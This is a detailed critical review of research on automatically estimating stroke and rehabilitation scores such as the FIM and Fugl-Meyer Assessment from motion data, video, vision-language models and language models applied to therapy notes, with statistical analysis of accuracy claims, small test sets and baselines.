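Masaki and colleagues describe their two classes as patients who can perform an activity independently (level 7) and patients who require assistance (levels 1 to 6). This misstates the scale, since patients at level 6 need no helper. A patient who climbs the stairs alone holding the handrail scores 6, and one who uses a wheelchair without help can score no higher than 6. The study's description wrongly counts both as requiring assistance.

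The size of the problem depends on how many patients were at level 6, but the study reports only counts that combine level 6 with the lower levels. If, hypothetically, 60 of the 204 patients below level 7 on stairs needed only the handrail, even a perfectly accurate version of this estimator would classify 204 patients as needing help when 144 did.

The researchers suggest that their method could screen for patients who may need support, but this would require a cut between scores of 5 and 6 instead of between 6 and 7. Since the therapists scored all seven levels, it should be possible to retrain the network with that cut, though its accuracy could be better or worse. Both cuts are difficult for software that works from a stick figure. The line between 6 and 7 often depends on a device and the line between 5 and 6 on a helper, and the stick figure includes neither. For example, the network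 has to infer from how a patient reaches or squats whether that patient would use a cane in the corridor.

*Motion Measurement and Analysis for Functional Independence Measure* (Matsuura, Hirata and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study from the same university, kept patients who needed help separate from those who did not. It sorted them into independent (level 7), modified independent (level 6) and assisted (levels 1 to 5) groups. Hirata and Kurita worked on both this study and the 2025 one. The patients wore markers while they did simple exercises, and a computer model of the muscles and skeleton calculated joint angles, the turning forces at the joints and muscle strength. Standard machine-learning methods then estimated each patient's group.

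Accuracy ranged from about 0.3 to about 0.9, depending on the item and the method. Guessing among three groups of equal size gives 0.33, so the worst results were no better than guessing. An accuracy of 0.9 could also be less impressive than it looks if most patients were in one group. Joint angles alone gave the best results for only two items, turning forces and muscle strength for seven, and all the measures together for another two. This suggests that the 2025 system lost useful information by dropping the markers and the muscle model. It is far easier to use on a ward but has no direct measure of force.

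Other researchers have recorded movements closer to the activities being scored. Hirota, Hamada and colleagues (2022), in *Estimation of Functional Independence Measure Motor Score*, proposed estimating the FIM motor total from gyroscopes worn while a stroke patient gets up from a bed or stands up from a chair a single time. Getting up is at least part of a transfer, which the FIM scores, so the link between the recording and the score is easier to defend.

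### A walking score from raised arms

In the 2025 study, some of the exercises that gave the best estimates were clearly related to the items they estimated. Reaching forward while standing, for example, tests much the same ability as standing up from a chair, which requires a person to bring the trunk forward over the feet without falling. But the exercise that best estimated the walking item was raising the arms while seated, which hardly involves the legs. The researchers excluded recordings of walking from this analysis, so the result does not mean that raising the arms is more informative than walking.

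Masaki and colleagues conclude that arm mobility is a key indicator of walking ability, and cite earlier evidence that arm swing affects gait stability. General frailty is a simpler explanation, because people who are very weak or ill tend to walk badly and also to raise their arms slowly and not very high. Software that detects arm weakness would therefore often estimate walking ability correctly without measuring anything specific to walking.

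A rough calculation shows how far frailty alone could go. Suppose frailty correlates at 0.8 with how well patients raise their arms and at 0.8 with how well they walk, and that nothing else connects the two. Arm raising and walking then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. If both follow a bell curve and each cut divides the patients in half, the share of patients who fall on the same side of both cuts is:

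1/2 + arcsin(0.64) / π = 0.72

The estimator's 74.33% is only slightly higher. The two correlations of 0.8 are hypothetical, so this does not prove that frailty explains the result, but one might expect a result of this size from a model that has learned nothing about legs.

For many patients, it makes no difference which explanation is right, because their arms and legs are about equally weak, but for the others it matters a great deal. A woman who broke her hip last week may raise both arms perfectly but be unable to cross the room, and a man with a stiff shoulder may walk without difficulty. The software would tend to score both patients incorrectly. It would also miss the woman's recovery, because her arm movements will look the same when she can walk again.

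Researchers could distinguish between the explanations using data like those Masaki and colleagues collected. They could test the software on patients whose arms and legs differ in function, such as people with hip fractures or shoulder injuries. They could also compare each estimate with patients' scores on other items. If the walking estimates match scores for grooming or eating about as well as they match scores for walking, the software is measuring general function, and calling its output a walking score is misleading.

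### What the attention maps show

The attention weights indicate which joints contribute most to the summary. In an example of a squat from Masaki and colleagues, the weights are largest on the legs and trunk and shift during the movement. They take this as a sign that the network has identified the key parts of the body.

That conclusion is too strong. A squat moves the legs and trunk, so the map could look the same whether the network had detected leg strength, slowness or an age-related stoop. The network also applies the weights after earlier layers have mixed the data, so the numbers weighted for the knee already include information from the hip and ankle and, through the recurrent layer, from other moments. For the seated arm exercise, even a map with all its weight on the shoulders would fit both the arm-swing and frailty explanations.

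Removing part of the input is more informative than looking at the map. If researchers hid the legs in the squat clips, retrained the network and found that accuracy barely fell, the legs could not have been essential, even if the map highlighted them strongly.

### Estimates of the Fugl-Meyer Assessment

Software can estimate a score more easily when it records the same movement that the therapist scores, as in the Fugl-Meyer Assessment. Patients perform set movements on request, and therapists score most items 0, 1 or 2. Researchers have been trying to automate the assessment's arm section for more than a decade.

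Otten, Kim and Son (2015), in *A Framework to Automate Assessment of Upper-Limb Motor Function Impairment*, first used a Kinect camera, which could not detect forearm twisting or track the fingers. It also had difficulty distinguishing a patient's arm from a wheelchair armrest, so they added a motion sensor, a glove and a pressure sensor. The system cut the time a clinician spent on each person by 82%, but they tested it on only eight healthy people and two stroke patients.

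*A Novel Automated RGB-D Sensor-Based Measurement of Voluntary Items* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) covered 30 of the 33 arm items, all but the three reflex tests. The system used one depth camera for the body, another for the hand, and pressure sensors on the objects patients gripped. A model trained on a therapist's scores rated 13 shoulder and elbow items, and fixed rules rated the rest. Most of these rules compared the affected arm with a normal reference and set the boundaries between scores of 0, 1 and 2 at one third and two thirds of that reference.

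In 20 patients, the software's total scores had a correlation of 0.981 with the therapist's, but only 80.83% of its item scores were correct. It was most accurate when the correct score was 2 (90.2%) and less accurate when it was 0 (78.3%) or 1 (75.1%). Most of the wrong scores were too high, with 16.3% of the 0s scored as 1s and 15% of the 1s scored as 2s. The average error was 0.21 points per item, or about 6 points over 30 items if every error went the same way. Some errors will have cancelled out, but because most were upward, the totals were probably a few points too high for many patients, which a correlation does not measure.

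The items scored least accurately also show how much accuracy depends on the camera's view. The system scored only 60% of patients correctly on moving a hand to the small of the back, where a camera in front of the patient can't follow it, and 55% on circling the wrist.

In studies from 2025 and 2026, researchers have mostly tried to simplify the equipment or make the output more detailed. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Estimation of Fugl–Meyer Assessment Upper-Extremity Sub-Scores*, put motion sensors on the hand, forearm, upper arm and trunk, and recorded seven movements in about ten minutes. Their network estimates separate scores for the shoulder and elbow, the wrist, the hand, and coordination, which is useful because two patients with the same total may need different therapy. When they tested each person with a network trained on the others, the correlation between the estimates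 and the therapist's scores was above 0.90 for all four parts.

However, only 15 people took part, and including four healthy people raises the correlations. The paper also describes a filter that keeps signals between 10 and 50 cycles per second, although most voluntary arm movement is slower than 10 cycles per second. Either this description is mistaken, or the network relied largely on tremor and jerks.

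In *AI-driven low-cost rehabilitation exergame as a lightweight framework for stroke assessment*, Tannús, Valentini and Naves (2026) had twelve people with chronic stroke play a rehabilitation game in front of an ordinary camera, without special sensors. Software then estimated their Fugl-Meyer scores from 16 features of their movements, such as the area the hand covered. The main result, that the estimates explained 89% of the variation in the scores of affected arms, comes from training on half of the 14 affected arms and testing on the other half. When the researchers instead left out one arm at a time for testing, the estimates explained only 32% to 55%.

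Tannús and colleagues prefer the higher figure, saying that splitting the data in half gave more stable predictions. The lower figures are more believable because they draw on all 14 arms instead of seven. The researchers also searched every combination of up to five of the 16 features, a total of 6,884 possible equations, so some equation was likely to fit seven test arms well by luck.

The game also has a milder version of the raised-arms problem. Across all 24 arms, the feature most strongly correlated with the Fugl-Meyer score was how tightly the hand was clenched (−0.76). The hand section accounts for only 14 of the 66 points, so hand clenching is partly a proxy for the rest of the arm. The game could therefore underestimate the score of a patient whose shoulder recovered before the hand.

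*Sensor-Based Classification of Post-Stroke Motor Impairment Using Fugl-Meyer Lower Extremity Scores* (Pinheiro, Abreu and colleagues, 2026) sorted 32 stroke patients into mild and moderate leg impairment using sensor data recorded as they walked. Electrical signals from the muscles gave better results than stride length and timing. The best model had a Matthews correlation of 0.85 during development and 0.70 in testing, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Results were worse when the test set included patients from a second hospital. Everyone in the study could walk, so the model does not apply to patients who cannot.

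Everyday activities have been studied less. Liao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Pilot Feasibility Study of an AI-Based Video Analysis System*, found that video analysis gave results comparable to manual assessment for balance and daily activities, but was not accurate enough for joint range of motion. The study had only ten patients, so these results are encouraging but preliminary. A larger project, *Enhancing Clinician Decision-Making via Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Expert Fusion for Stroke Rehabilitation* (2026), used videos of 105 stroke survivors to estimate ARAT scores.

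### General vision-language models

All these systems need recordings of patients, either for training or for setting their rules, and such recordings are scarce. A vision-language model takes video frames and a written question and answers in words. It might be able to score a patient without being trained for the task, because it has already learned from very large collections of images and text.

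Li, Kamalakannan and colleagues (2025) tested this at New York University in *The Potential and Limitations of Vision-Language Models for Human Motion Understanding*. The November 2025 preprint included 51 stroke survivors and 29 healthy controls, but the July 2026 journal version, *Vision-language models for human motion understanding*, lists 20 controls. In both versions, the Fugl-Meyer test covered a smaller group of 24 stroke survivors and four controls.

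For most items, the researchers gave the model eight still frames from a clip of the movement, usually less than ten seconds long. They tried two ways of asking for a score. In one, the model got the full instructions that a human rater would use and had to describe its observations before choosing 0, 1 or 2. In the other, it answered yes-or-no questions, and fixed rules turned the answers into a score.

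Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model from 2025, estimated nearly the same total scores for severely impaired patients as for healthy people. Its errors on the different sections of the scale were about as large as those from giving every item a 1 regardless of the video. It did not score any item consistently well. In one clip, a severely impaired patient tried to raise an arm but barely moved it. The human rater scored this 0, but the model's output described the movement as completed.

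In a separate experiment, the researchers picked out moments when one hand was moving and the other was still, and asked the model about each hand in turn. More than 60% of the time, the model classified the still hand as moving. This fault is especially serious for stroke, which usually weakens one side of the body, because a scoring system with it would credit a paralysed arm with movements made by the healthy one. Cropping the picture around the correct hand helped somewhat, but not when the hands overlapped.

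The models were better at recognising what a patient was doing. A smaller model in the same family chose the correct activity from nine options, such as eating or combing hair, in 77.5% of videos. Accuracy fell from 87.2% for healthy people to 56.7% for those with severe impairment, who sometimes did the activity in an unusual way or did not finish it. Overall accuracy was only 53.4% before the researchers rewrote the activity descriptions in the model's own vocabulary, for instance by calling a comb a "small rectangular object". Larger models were less accurate even with the same rewording.

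The New York researchers tested 15 open models released by 2025, so their results are weak evidence about newer models. Results from spring 2026 are mixed. *Can Vision Language Models Judge Action Quality?* (April 2026) tested Gemini 3, Qwen3-VL and other models on videos of fitness exercises, diving and figure skating. The models judged movement quality poorly, even after the researchers rephrased the task to counter the models' biases. The Fugl-Meyer requires a similar judgment of how well somebody carries out a set movement, although none of the videos came from a rehabilitation ward.

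*Can Multimodal Large Language Models Understand Pathologic Movements?* (May 2026) reports more encouraging results. On 90 videos of epileptic seizures, general models without task-specific training outperformed networks trained for the task on 13 of 18 features. The comparison may overstate the general models' ability, because networks trained on so few videos are weak baselines. Recognising a feature of a seizure is also a different task from grading a movement. The results do show that these models can recognise some features of unusual, involuntary movements.

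Another approach is to have other software take the measurements. *OGA-AID*, a system described in April 2026, gives a group of language models both video of stroke patients walking and measurements of their joint movements. Its draft reports were better than those of models that did the whole task in one step. This fits with the failures in New York, where the models had trouble with small movements and depth, both of which motion capture can measure directly.

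A general model that estimates Fugl-Meyer scores poorly might still estimate FIM scores well, because the FIM depends less on how smoothly an arm moves than on whether the patient uses a walking frame, whether someone else cut up the food, and whether a nurse has a hand on the patient's back. A stick figure omits these details, whereas a general model receives the whole image and does best when it only has to recognise what is there. The New York researchers did not ask about helpers or walking aids, so this use is untested. However, the models sometimes reported that a hand was gripping an object when it was only hovering nearby. A model that made the same mistake with a nurse's hands would confuse standing by with lifting, and score a patient who needs only supervision 4 or lower instead of 5.

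## Scores estimated from therapy notes

A therapist's note can supply details that a camera misses. If a physical therapist writes that a woman stood up from the bed with a hand on her back and had to be reminded to lock her wheelchair, software does not have to infer from an image whether anyone helped. The main test of this approach on the FIM is the October 2026 study by Nishiyama and colleagues, who used five years of notes from a municipal hospital in Moriyama, Japan. All 842 patients were 65 or older; 461 had broken a hip, 233 had had a stroke caused by a blocked artery, and 148 had a fractured vertebra. Physical and occupational therapists wrote most of the 164,039 notes, and speech therapists wrote the rest, all about stroke patients.

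The researchers used gemma-2-9b-it, a small language model that Google released in 2024. It ran on a computer inside the hospital, so the notes never left the building. It was not trained to score the FIM. The researchers gave it each note with a shortened guide to the seven levels, and told it to score each of the 18 items or mark the item as impossible to estimate. The guide left out the detailed rules for individual items, such as the rule that a patient scores 5 for eating if someone else cuts their meat.

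The reference scores came from nurses and therapists, who jointly rated the patients at admission, every two or four weeks after that, and at discharge.

### Two ways to count the successes

With 18 items per note, the model had 2,952,702 chances to return a score, and it did so 980,000 times (33.2%). For 170,744 of those chances, there was a reference score from the same day:

| Outcome | Number | Share of estimates | Share of all opportunities |
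|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly right | 26,285 | 45.9% | 15.4% |
| Wrong by one point | 18,196 | 31.8% | 10.7% |
| Wrong by two points or more | 12,765 | 22.3% | 7.5% |
| No estimate | 113,498 | – | 66.5% |

The model was therefore within one point for 77.7% of the estimates it gave, which indicates how far a nurse can rely on a score that appears on the screen. It often gave no estimate, so it was within one point for only 26.1% of the scores it could have given. This lower figure indicates how often a single note will produce a usable score.

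The lower figure, 26.1%, understates how well the model interprets notes. If a note describes only stair practice, the model should give no score for memory, but this is counted as a failure. The higher figure has a more serious weakness, because developers can raise it by making the model score fewer items. A model that scored only the clearest tenth of cases might be within one point 95% of the time but be of little use to a ward. Two models can be compared only if researchers report both how often each one gives a score and how accurate its scores are, or test both on the same notes and items.

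On average, a note produced scores for about six of the 18 FIM items. The researchers did not fill in the missing scores, so their results give no evidence about FIM totals.

Nishiyama and colleagues warn that therapists may write more on days with a FIM rating, which would make the model look more accurate than it is on ordinary notes. The model returned a score almost equally often on rating days (33.5%) and overall (33.2%), so therapists probably did not cover many more items on rating days. They could still have described those items more precisely.

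### Items that therapists rarely write about

The chance of getting a score depended heavily on the item and on who wrote the note. The last column below combines the study's counts for all three groups of patients:

| FIM item | Physical therapy, stroke | Occupational therapy, stroke | Speech therapy, stroke | All notes, all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed, chair or wheelchair transfer | 95% | 85% | 7% | 85% |
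| Walking or wheelchair | 95% | 71% | 6% | 83% |
| Toileting | 82% | 70% | 4% | 77% |
| Comprehension | 34% | 33% | 79% | 34% |
| Stairs | 15% | 3% | 0% | 10% |
| Memory | 1% | 10% | 38% | 8% |
| Problem solving | 0.3% | 7% | 30% | 5% |
| Bladder management | 4% | 10% | 1% | 4% |
| Bowel management | 4% | 7% | 1% | 4% |
| Tub or shower transfer | 0.4% | 10% | 0% | 4% |

Bladder and bowel scores depend on how often a patient has accidents and who deals with them. Nurses handle this on the ward, so therapists seldom mention it in their notes. Tub transfers are probably also rare in the notes because patients usually bathe outside therapy sessions.

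A ward could combine several notes. Suppose a stroke patient has one note from each kind of therapist on the same day, and whether one note yields a score is independent of the others. The chance that at least one yields a toileting score is 1 − 0.18 × 0.30 × 0.96, or about 95%. For bladder management, it is about 13%. Nishiyama and colleagues recommend adding nursing records, which should help, but an experienced FIM trainer could not score bladder management consistently from patients' files.

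Four items (bed transfers, walking, toileting and toilet transfers) account for just over half of all the estimates. The study's overall accuracy therefore largely reflects accuracy on these items and gives little information about accuracy on those in the lower half of the table.

For hip-fracture patients, the model returned a grooming score for 42% of physical therapists' notes but only 20% of occupational therapists' notes, although grooming is a core part of occupational therapy. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model scored only what therapists had written down. Physical therapists may have included a summary of daily activities in their notes, or the model may have inferred the score from other information, such as the patient's ability to walk alone. Nishiyama and colleagues acknowledge that the shortened guide does not guarantee that a note contains explicit evidence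 for each score. They suggest a two-step design in which software first extracts the relevant passages and then applies the rules for each item, so that a therapist can check the evidence.

### Accuracy by profession and severity

The mean absolute error over all estimates was 0.90 points. Among stroke patients, it was 0.79 for occupational therapists' notes, 0.90 for physical therapists' notes and 1.16 for speech therapists' notes. Occupational therapists often describe a transfer as part of an everyday task, such as getting onto the toilet, which is close to what the FIM rates. Speech therapists tend to record results on exercises such as reading aloud, which may not indicate how well a patient makes himself understood in everyday conversation.

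Pooled over all items and patients, quadratic weighted kappa was 0.713, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.694 to 0.731. The researchers also grouped the estimates by the patient's score on the same item at admission. The ranges below cover the three diagnoses:

| Score on the item at admission | Average error | Mean absolute error | Quadratic weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | +0.71 to +0.76 | 1.10 to 1.31 | 0.55 to 0.65 |
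| 3–4 | +0.11 to +0.15 | 0.88 to 0.97 | 0.56 to 0.58 |
| 5–7 | −0.20 to −0.14 | 0.66 to 0.74 | 0.48 to 0.58 |

A ward where nearly everyone arrives very dependent should expect a kappa like those in the first row, not the pooled 0.713.

The model overrated the most dependent group by about 0.7 points per item. The groups are based on scores at admission, so this figure includes later ratings of patients who had since improved. The model probably overrated patients who were still at level 1 or 2 on the day of the note by more than 0.7 points, since they were furthest from the middle of the scale.

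### Why the model overrated dependent patients

The overrating could occur because the notes record capacity or because the estimates drift towards the middle of the scale. These two causes would produce different patterns of error.

A gap between capacity and performance cannot fully explain the errors, because the model slightly underestimated the scores of the patients who were most independent at admission. Few patients manage better alone on the ward than with a therapist beside them, so scoring capacity should raise estimates or leave them unchanged, whereas drift explains errors in both directions.

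The average error, however, was positive for physical and occupational therapists' notes in all three diagnoses, between 0.10 and 0.30 points, whereas drift towards the hospital's own average score would leave an average error of about zero. The error was also consistently smaller for occupational therapists' notes, which are closer to daily life, as expected if capacity played a part. This evidence is weak because the differences between the professions were less than 0.1 points and the two sets of notes covered different items. A positive error might also arise if a model never trained on this hospital's scores drifted towards a value above the hospital's average. Capacity and drift probably both contribute to the error, in unknown proportions.

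How much each cause contributes matters because the remedies differ. If drift is the main cause, developers can correct much of the average error by stretching the estimates. If the notes describe a different situation from the one the FIM rates, the gap will vary from patient to patient, and developers will need to give the software information from the ward at night and at weekends.

### Comparison with the last recorded score

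The researchers compared the model with two very simple methods. One gave each patient the most common score on each item for their diagnosis. Its mean absolute error was 1.66, compared with 0.90 for the model, so the model was clearly using information about individual patients from the notes.

The other method repeated the patient's last recorded score, and it beat the model. This comparison covers the 43,718 estimates for which an earlier score existed:

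| Scores compared | Number | Error of the model | Error of the last recorded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43,718 | 0.825 | 0.648 |
| Unchanged since the last rating | 28,472 | 0.821 | 0 |
| Changed since the last rating | 15,246 | 0.834 | 1.859 |

The first row is the one that applies to a real decision, because a nurse with a ten-day-old score and a new estimate does not know whether the patient's score has changed. If she knew it was unchanged, she would not need an estimate. The researchers could separate the two groups only because staff had rated the patients again. Splitting the cases this way also guarantees that the last score has no error in the middle row and is wrong by at least one point in every case in the bottom row. The model's error in the bottom row was less than half that of the last score, but this is weaker evidence for the model than it appears.

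The model would do better on a ward where scores changed more often. Its error was about the same whether or not the score had changed, while the error of the last score is the share of scores that changed multiplied by the average size of a change. The two are equal when:

share changed = 0.825 / 1.859 = 0.44

In this hospital, the share was 35%. The last score had a lower error than the model's estimate whether the gap was up to 14 days, 15 to 28 days, or 29 days or more. The difference was small enough to be due to chance only for gaps of 15 to 28 days.

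The comparison with the previous score may make the model look better than it is. The researchers could check estimates only on rating days, when the previous score was at its oldest, but hospitals want estimates mainly for the days in between, when fewer scores will have changed. They also used scores from earlier hospital stays if there was nothing more recent, and a score from before a hip fracture is a poor guide to function after it. On the other hand, staff who can look up the previous score may repeat it out of habit, which would make the previous score seem more accurate than it is.

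### Combining the last score with the notes

The obvious next step is to keep the last score unless the notes suggest that the patient has changed. The study's figures show how good such a rule would have to be. Each real change it detects replaces an average error of 1.859 with one of 0.834, which saves 1.025 points. Each false alarm replaces a correct score with an average error of 0.821. If the rule detects a share d of the real changes and wrongly flags a share f of the unchanged scores, the overall error is:

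error = 0.648 − 0.357d + 0.535f

The multiplier of d is the error removed by detecting a change, weighted by how common changed scores were, and the multiplier of f is the error added by a false alarm, weighted by how common unchanged scores were. The rule reduces the error only if d is more than about 1.5 times f. Detecting 70% of changes with 20% false alarms would cut the error to about 0.5. Detecting 50% with 40% false alarms would raise it to 0.68, worse than ignoring the notes. Even detecting every change with no false alarms would leave an error of 0.29, because the model is often wrong about the new score. The calculation assumes that the model is as accurate on flagged scores as on the rest.

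The flag needs to be based on evidence such as several consecutive notes that indicate change in the same direction, or a sentence stating that the patient walked to the dining room alone for the first time. A difference between the estimate and the last score is not enough, because replacing the last score whenever the two differ means always using the model's estimate, with its error of 0.825.

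To show that a combined method works, researchers would have to test it on all patients, including those who had not changed, and get a smaller error than by using the last score alone. They would need extra FIM ratings between the scheduled ones, by staff who had not seen the estimates. The method should also be more accurate than a rule that allows for normal recovery, since 91% of the changes in this study were improvements. A formula based on the last score and the number of days since admission might predict some of that improvement without using the notes.

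### Comparing the model with human readers

Nishiyama and colleagues had no second ratings and no human scores based on the notes alone, so they could not tell how much of the error came from the model, the staff or gaps in the notes.

In *Measuring Depression Severity With Clinical Global Impression–Severity Scale Scores From Clinical Notes* (Li, Zirikly and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists and several language models scored the same 77 notes on a seven-level scale of how ill a patient is. The psychiatrists worked independently, and weighted kappa between any two of them was 0.77 or 0.78. Kappa between OpenAI's GPT-4o and individual psychiatrists ranged from about 0.70 to 0.83, so the model agreed with them roughly as closely as they agreed with each other. Meta's Llama 4 agreed with them less, with kappas of 0.50 to 0.68.

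GPT-4o's scores agreed much more closely with the psychiatrists' average score on longer notes (0.92) than on notes below the median length of 1,007 words (0.72). Agreement could therefore be lower in rehabilitation, where notes may be short. The psychiatrists never met the patients, so the study cannot show whether the notes described them accurately.

*Using Large Language Models to Extract and Assess Mobility Documentation* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared a model with geriatricians in checking 104 notes for seven topics, including falls, walking aids and daily activities. The model agreed with a geriatrician less closely (kappa 0.65) than two geriatricians agreed with each other (kappa 0.82), even though the task was only to identify what the notes covered and did not require a score.

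Researchers also need to remove any scores written in the notes, or the software may copy them. Kaster, Hillis and colleagues (2025), in *Automated extraction of functional biomarkers of verbal and ambulatory ability*, deleted the names of the relevant scales from notes on people with cerebral palsy, along with the 15 characters on either side of each name. Nishiyama and colleagues gave their model unredacted notes and do not describe a similar step. Only 46% of the model's estimates were exactly right, so it cannot have copied most of them, but copying could have raised its accuracy on some items.

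### Easier tasks and higher figures

Other recent studies report higher accuracy, usually on easier tasks. Silva, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of the Modified Rankin Scale in Electronic Health Records*, trained a model to estimate disability after stroke on a seven-level scale, from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). The model gave the right score for 77% of 2,290 passages, and weighted kappa was 0.92.

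Researchers made the model's task easier by reading each record, assigning the score, and picking out the passage that mattered most for it, so the model never had to find the evidence in a full note. They also left out cases on which they could not agree. The 2,290 passages were 65% of the 3,530 the study could have collected. If the missing ones count as failures, as in the stricter count for the FIM study, the share of correct scores falls from 77% to 50%. Even with the selected passages, the model was right for only 25% of those with a score of 2 (the abstract gives 28%). The usual threshold of independence on this scale is between 2 and 3, much like the one between 5 and 6 on the FIM.

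Yes-or-no questions are easier still. Kaster and colleagues asked three GPT models whether a person could walk without aid, using 8,707 notes on 385 people with cerebral palsy or rare genetic conditions that affect development. They compared the answers with separate assessments of the same people. The F1 score, which combines the share of the software's positive findings that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, was above 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1. At first, the models counted people who walked with a frame or with someone's help as able to walk without aid, and the researchers had to add an explicit instruction to correct this. Estimating FIM scores requires more of these distinctions, because walking with a frame, with someone standing by or with a supporting hand each leads to a different score.

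Liu, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Mobility Functional Status Ascertainment in Electronic Health Records using Large Language Models*, measured how often a model goes beyond the text. They used Llama 3 to find mentions of five kinds of mobility in 600 notes from three American institutions and to classify each as impaired or not. The model's F1 score per patient for finding the right kinds of mobility was 0.876. It rose to 0.962 when the researchers also accepted inferences they considered clinically reasonable, such as concluding from "right hand pain, hand swelling" that a patient had trouble handling objects. That inference may well be true, but the note does not establish it or indicate how much help the patient needs, so the stricter figure is the better guide for FIM scoring.

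Their categories come from the International Classification of Functioning, Disability and Health (ICF), a World Health Organization system that grades problems from 0 to 4. Software that outputs ICF grades cannot provide full FIM scores because some grades cover more than one FIM level. In *Development of a Conversion Table to Link Clinical Scale Scores to ICF* (2024), 458 Japanese rehabilitation professionals matched the two scales, and their median answers put FIM levels 2 and 3 in one grade and levels 4 and 5 in another.

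Errors are easier to catch when a model quotes the passage behind each finding. *Prototyping and evaluation of a clinical decision support system in long-term care* describes a small language model that did this while running locally in German nursing homes. Experts fully agreed with 89 of its 106 findings on mobility and daily life (84%) and rejected 11. However, reviewing existing answers makes agreement more likely, and the percentage does not count anything the model overlooked. In *Natural language processing (NLP)-assisted assessment of neurologic severity and functional outcomes*, software only found the passages about function, and two people then assigned the disability score. This saves less time but leaves the judgement to trained readers.

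A better model would probably improve on the FIM results from Moriyama. *Harnessing large language models for reliable automatic Charlson Comorbidity Index scoring* compared 17 models on the same lists of diagnoses from 200 patients. Their accuracy in calculating the index, which scores a patient's other illnesses, ranged from 34% to 79%. The best open model, which a hospital can run on its own computers, matched the best commercial one. But 22% to 32% of the errors came from lists too incomplete for anyone to score. Similarly, even a stronger model could not reliably score bladder control from a therapy note that never mentions it.

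## Small samples and repeated patients

A test on a few dozen patients gives only a rough estimate of the software's accuracy, and the test set is usually much smaller than the patient count in a paper's abstract. In *Movement-Specific Analysis for FIM Score Classification Using Spatio-Temporal Deep Learning*, Masaki and colleagues had 276 cases for the stairs item, 72 of them at level 7, and kept a fifth for testing. The test set therefore contained about 14 cases at level 7 and 41 below it. The balanced accuracy of 70.09% for stairs comes from those 55 cases.

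### How far chance could move the result

Suppose the network was right for 70% of the test patients in each class, and each case came from a different patient. The standard error of the balanced accuracy is then:

standard error = ½ × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 14 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 41) = 0.071

The 95% interval is 70% ± 1.96 × 7.1 percentage points, or about 56% to 84%. Software at the bottom of that range would be little better than giving every patient the same answer, which would be right 50% of the time, while software at the top might be useful for screening.

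Most of this uncertainty comes from the smaller class, the 14 patients at level 7. They contribute 0.015 to the sum under the square root, compared with 0.005 from the other 41 patients. Adding 14 more patients at level 7 would narrow the interval from ±14 points to ±11, while adding 41 more at the lower levels would narrow it only to ±13.

Fourteen patients at level 7 are too few to estimate the software's error rate precisely. Even if it made no errors among them, its true error rate for such patients could still be about 19%, because software with that error rate would get all 14 right about 5% of the time (0.81¹⁴ ≈ 0.05).

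The interval of 56% to 84% is probably a little too narrow. In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) checked how often 95% intervals contain the true value. Using 19 trained models and 12 medical image classification tasks, they drew thousands of artificial test sets that resembled the real data and calculated an interval for each. Intervals for ordinary accuracy were about as reliable as they should be with 50 cases, but intervals for balanced accuracy needed about 150. With 50 cases, 18 of the 23 worst failures for balanced accuracy came from datasets that have classes of unequal size, as the stairs data do. For a typical model, narrowing the interval for balanced accuracy to five percentage points took about 1,000 cases.

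André and colleagues found that the Wilson interval works best for a simple proportion in very small groups. If the network was right for 10 of the 14 patients at level 7, the Wilson interval for its accuracy at that level is 45% to 88%.

### What the published ± describes

The study gives the stairs result as 70.09 ± 7.23%, where 7.23 is the standard deviation across ten training runs, each started from a different random number, or seed. Readers could mistake it for a 95% margin of error, which would give a range of 63% to 77%, half as wide as the interval calculated above.

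The spread across training runs and the uncertainty from sampling patients are unrelated. If all ten runs had produced the same network, the study would have reported ±0 but would still have tested only 14 patients at level 7. Testing 10,000 patients would almost eliminate the sampling uncertainty, but the runs could still differ by seven points.

Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, combine two sources of uncertainty by adding their variances. One is the model, which would have turned out differently with other training patients, and the other is the limited test sample. In their case study, the model accounted for 12% to 78% of the total variance, depending on the performance measure. Comparing runs with different random seeds captures only some of the model's share, because every run uses the same training patients.

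A hospital that installed one of the ten stairs networks would face both kinds of variation. Their combined standard deviation could be as large as √(7.1² + 7.2²), or about 10 percentage points, so the network's true balanced accuracy might be anywhere from about 50% to 90%.

### Picking the best result on the test data

For each FIM item, Masaki and colleagues compared ten exercises and put the one with the highest balanced accuracy in their summary. They made this comparison on the same test data they used to calculate the published accuracy. Even if all ten exercises were equally informative, one would score highest by chance, and its published accuracy would be too high.

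The size of this effect is easy to estimate. Suppose every exercise had a true balanced accuracy of 68%, the study's average over all exercises and items, and chance moved each measured result by a standard deviation of about 6 points. The highest of ten independent results lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The exercises shared many of the same test patients, so their errors were probably correlated, and this makes the effect smaller. With a correlation of 0.5, the expected best result is:

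68 + 1.54 × 6 × √(1 − 0.5) = 74.5%

The five best results in the study average 73.3%, about what one would expect if no exercise were better than any other. Some exercises may well be better, since reaching forward while standing is plausibly related to transfers, but these figures are weak evidence of that. Luck is another possible reason why raising the arms while seated gave the best estimates of walking.

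Developers can avoid the problem by dividing the patients into three groups. They train on the first, use the second to choose the exercise and any settings, and test on the third only after every choice is final. The result on the third group is unbiased because those patients played no part in any decision. However, splitting 72 patients at level 7 three ways leaves very few in each group.

### Cross-validation

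Cross-validation makes better use of a small dataset. Researchers divide the patients into, say, five groups, called folds. They train a model on four folds, test it on the fifth, and repeat this until each fold has been the test set once. Every patient is then used for testing, but only with a model trained on other patients.

This works only if the researchers repeat every choice within each round. If they first use all the patients to pick the best exercise and then cross-validate that exercise alone, the test patients have already influenced the choice. Nested cross-validation prevents this. For the stairs item it would go as follows:

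1. Set aside one fold.
2. Compare the ten exercises by cross-validation within the other four folds, and choose the best.
3. Train a network for that exercise on all four folds, and test it on the fold set aside.
4. Repeat with each of the other folds, choosing the exercise afresh every time.

Different rounds may choose different exercises. The final figure is the accuracy of the whole procedure, including that choice, so selecting the best-performing exercise does not inflate it. All 72 patients at level 7 would now be included in the test, and at a balanced accuracy of 70% the interval would narrow to about 64% to 76%.

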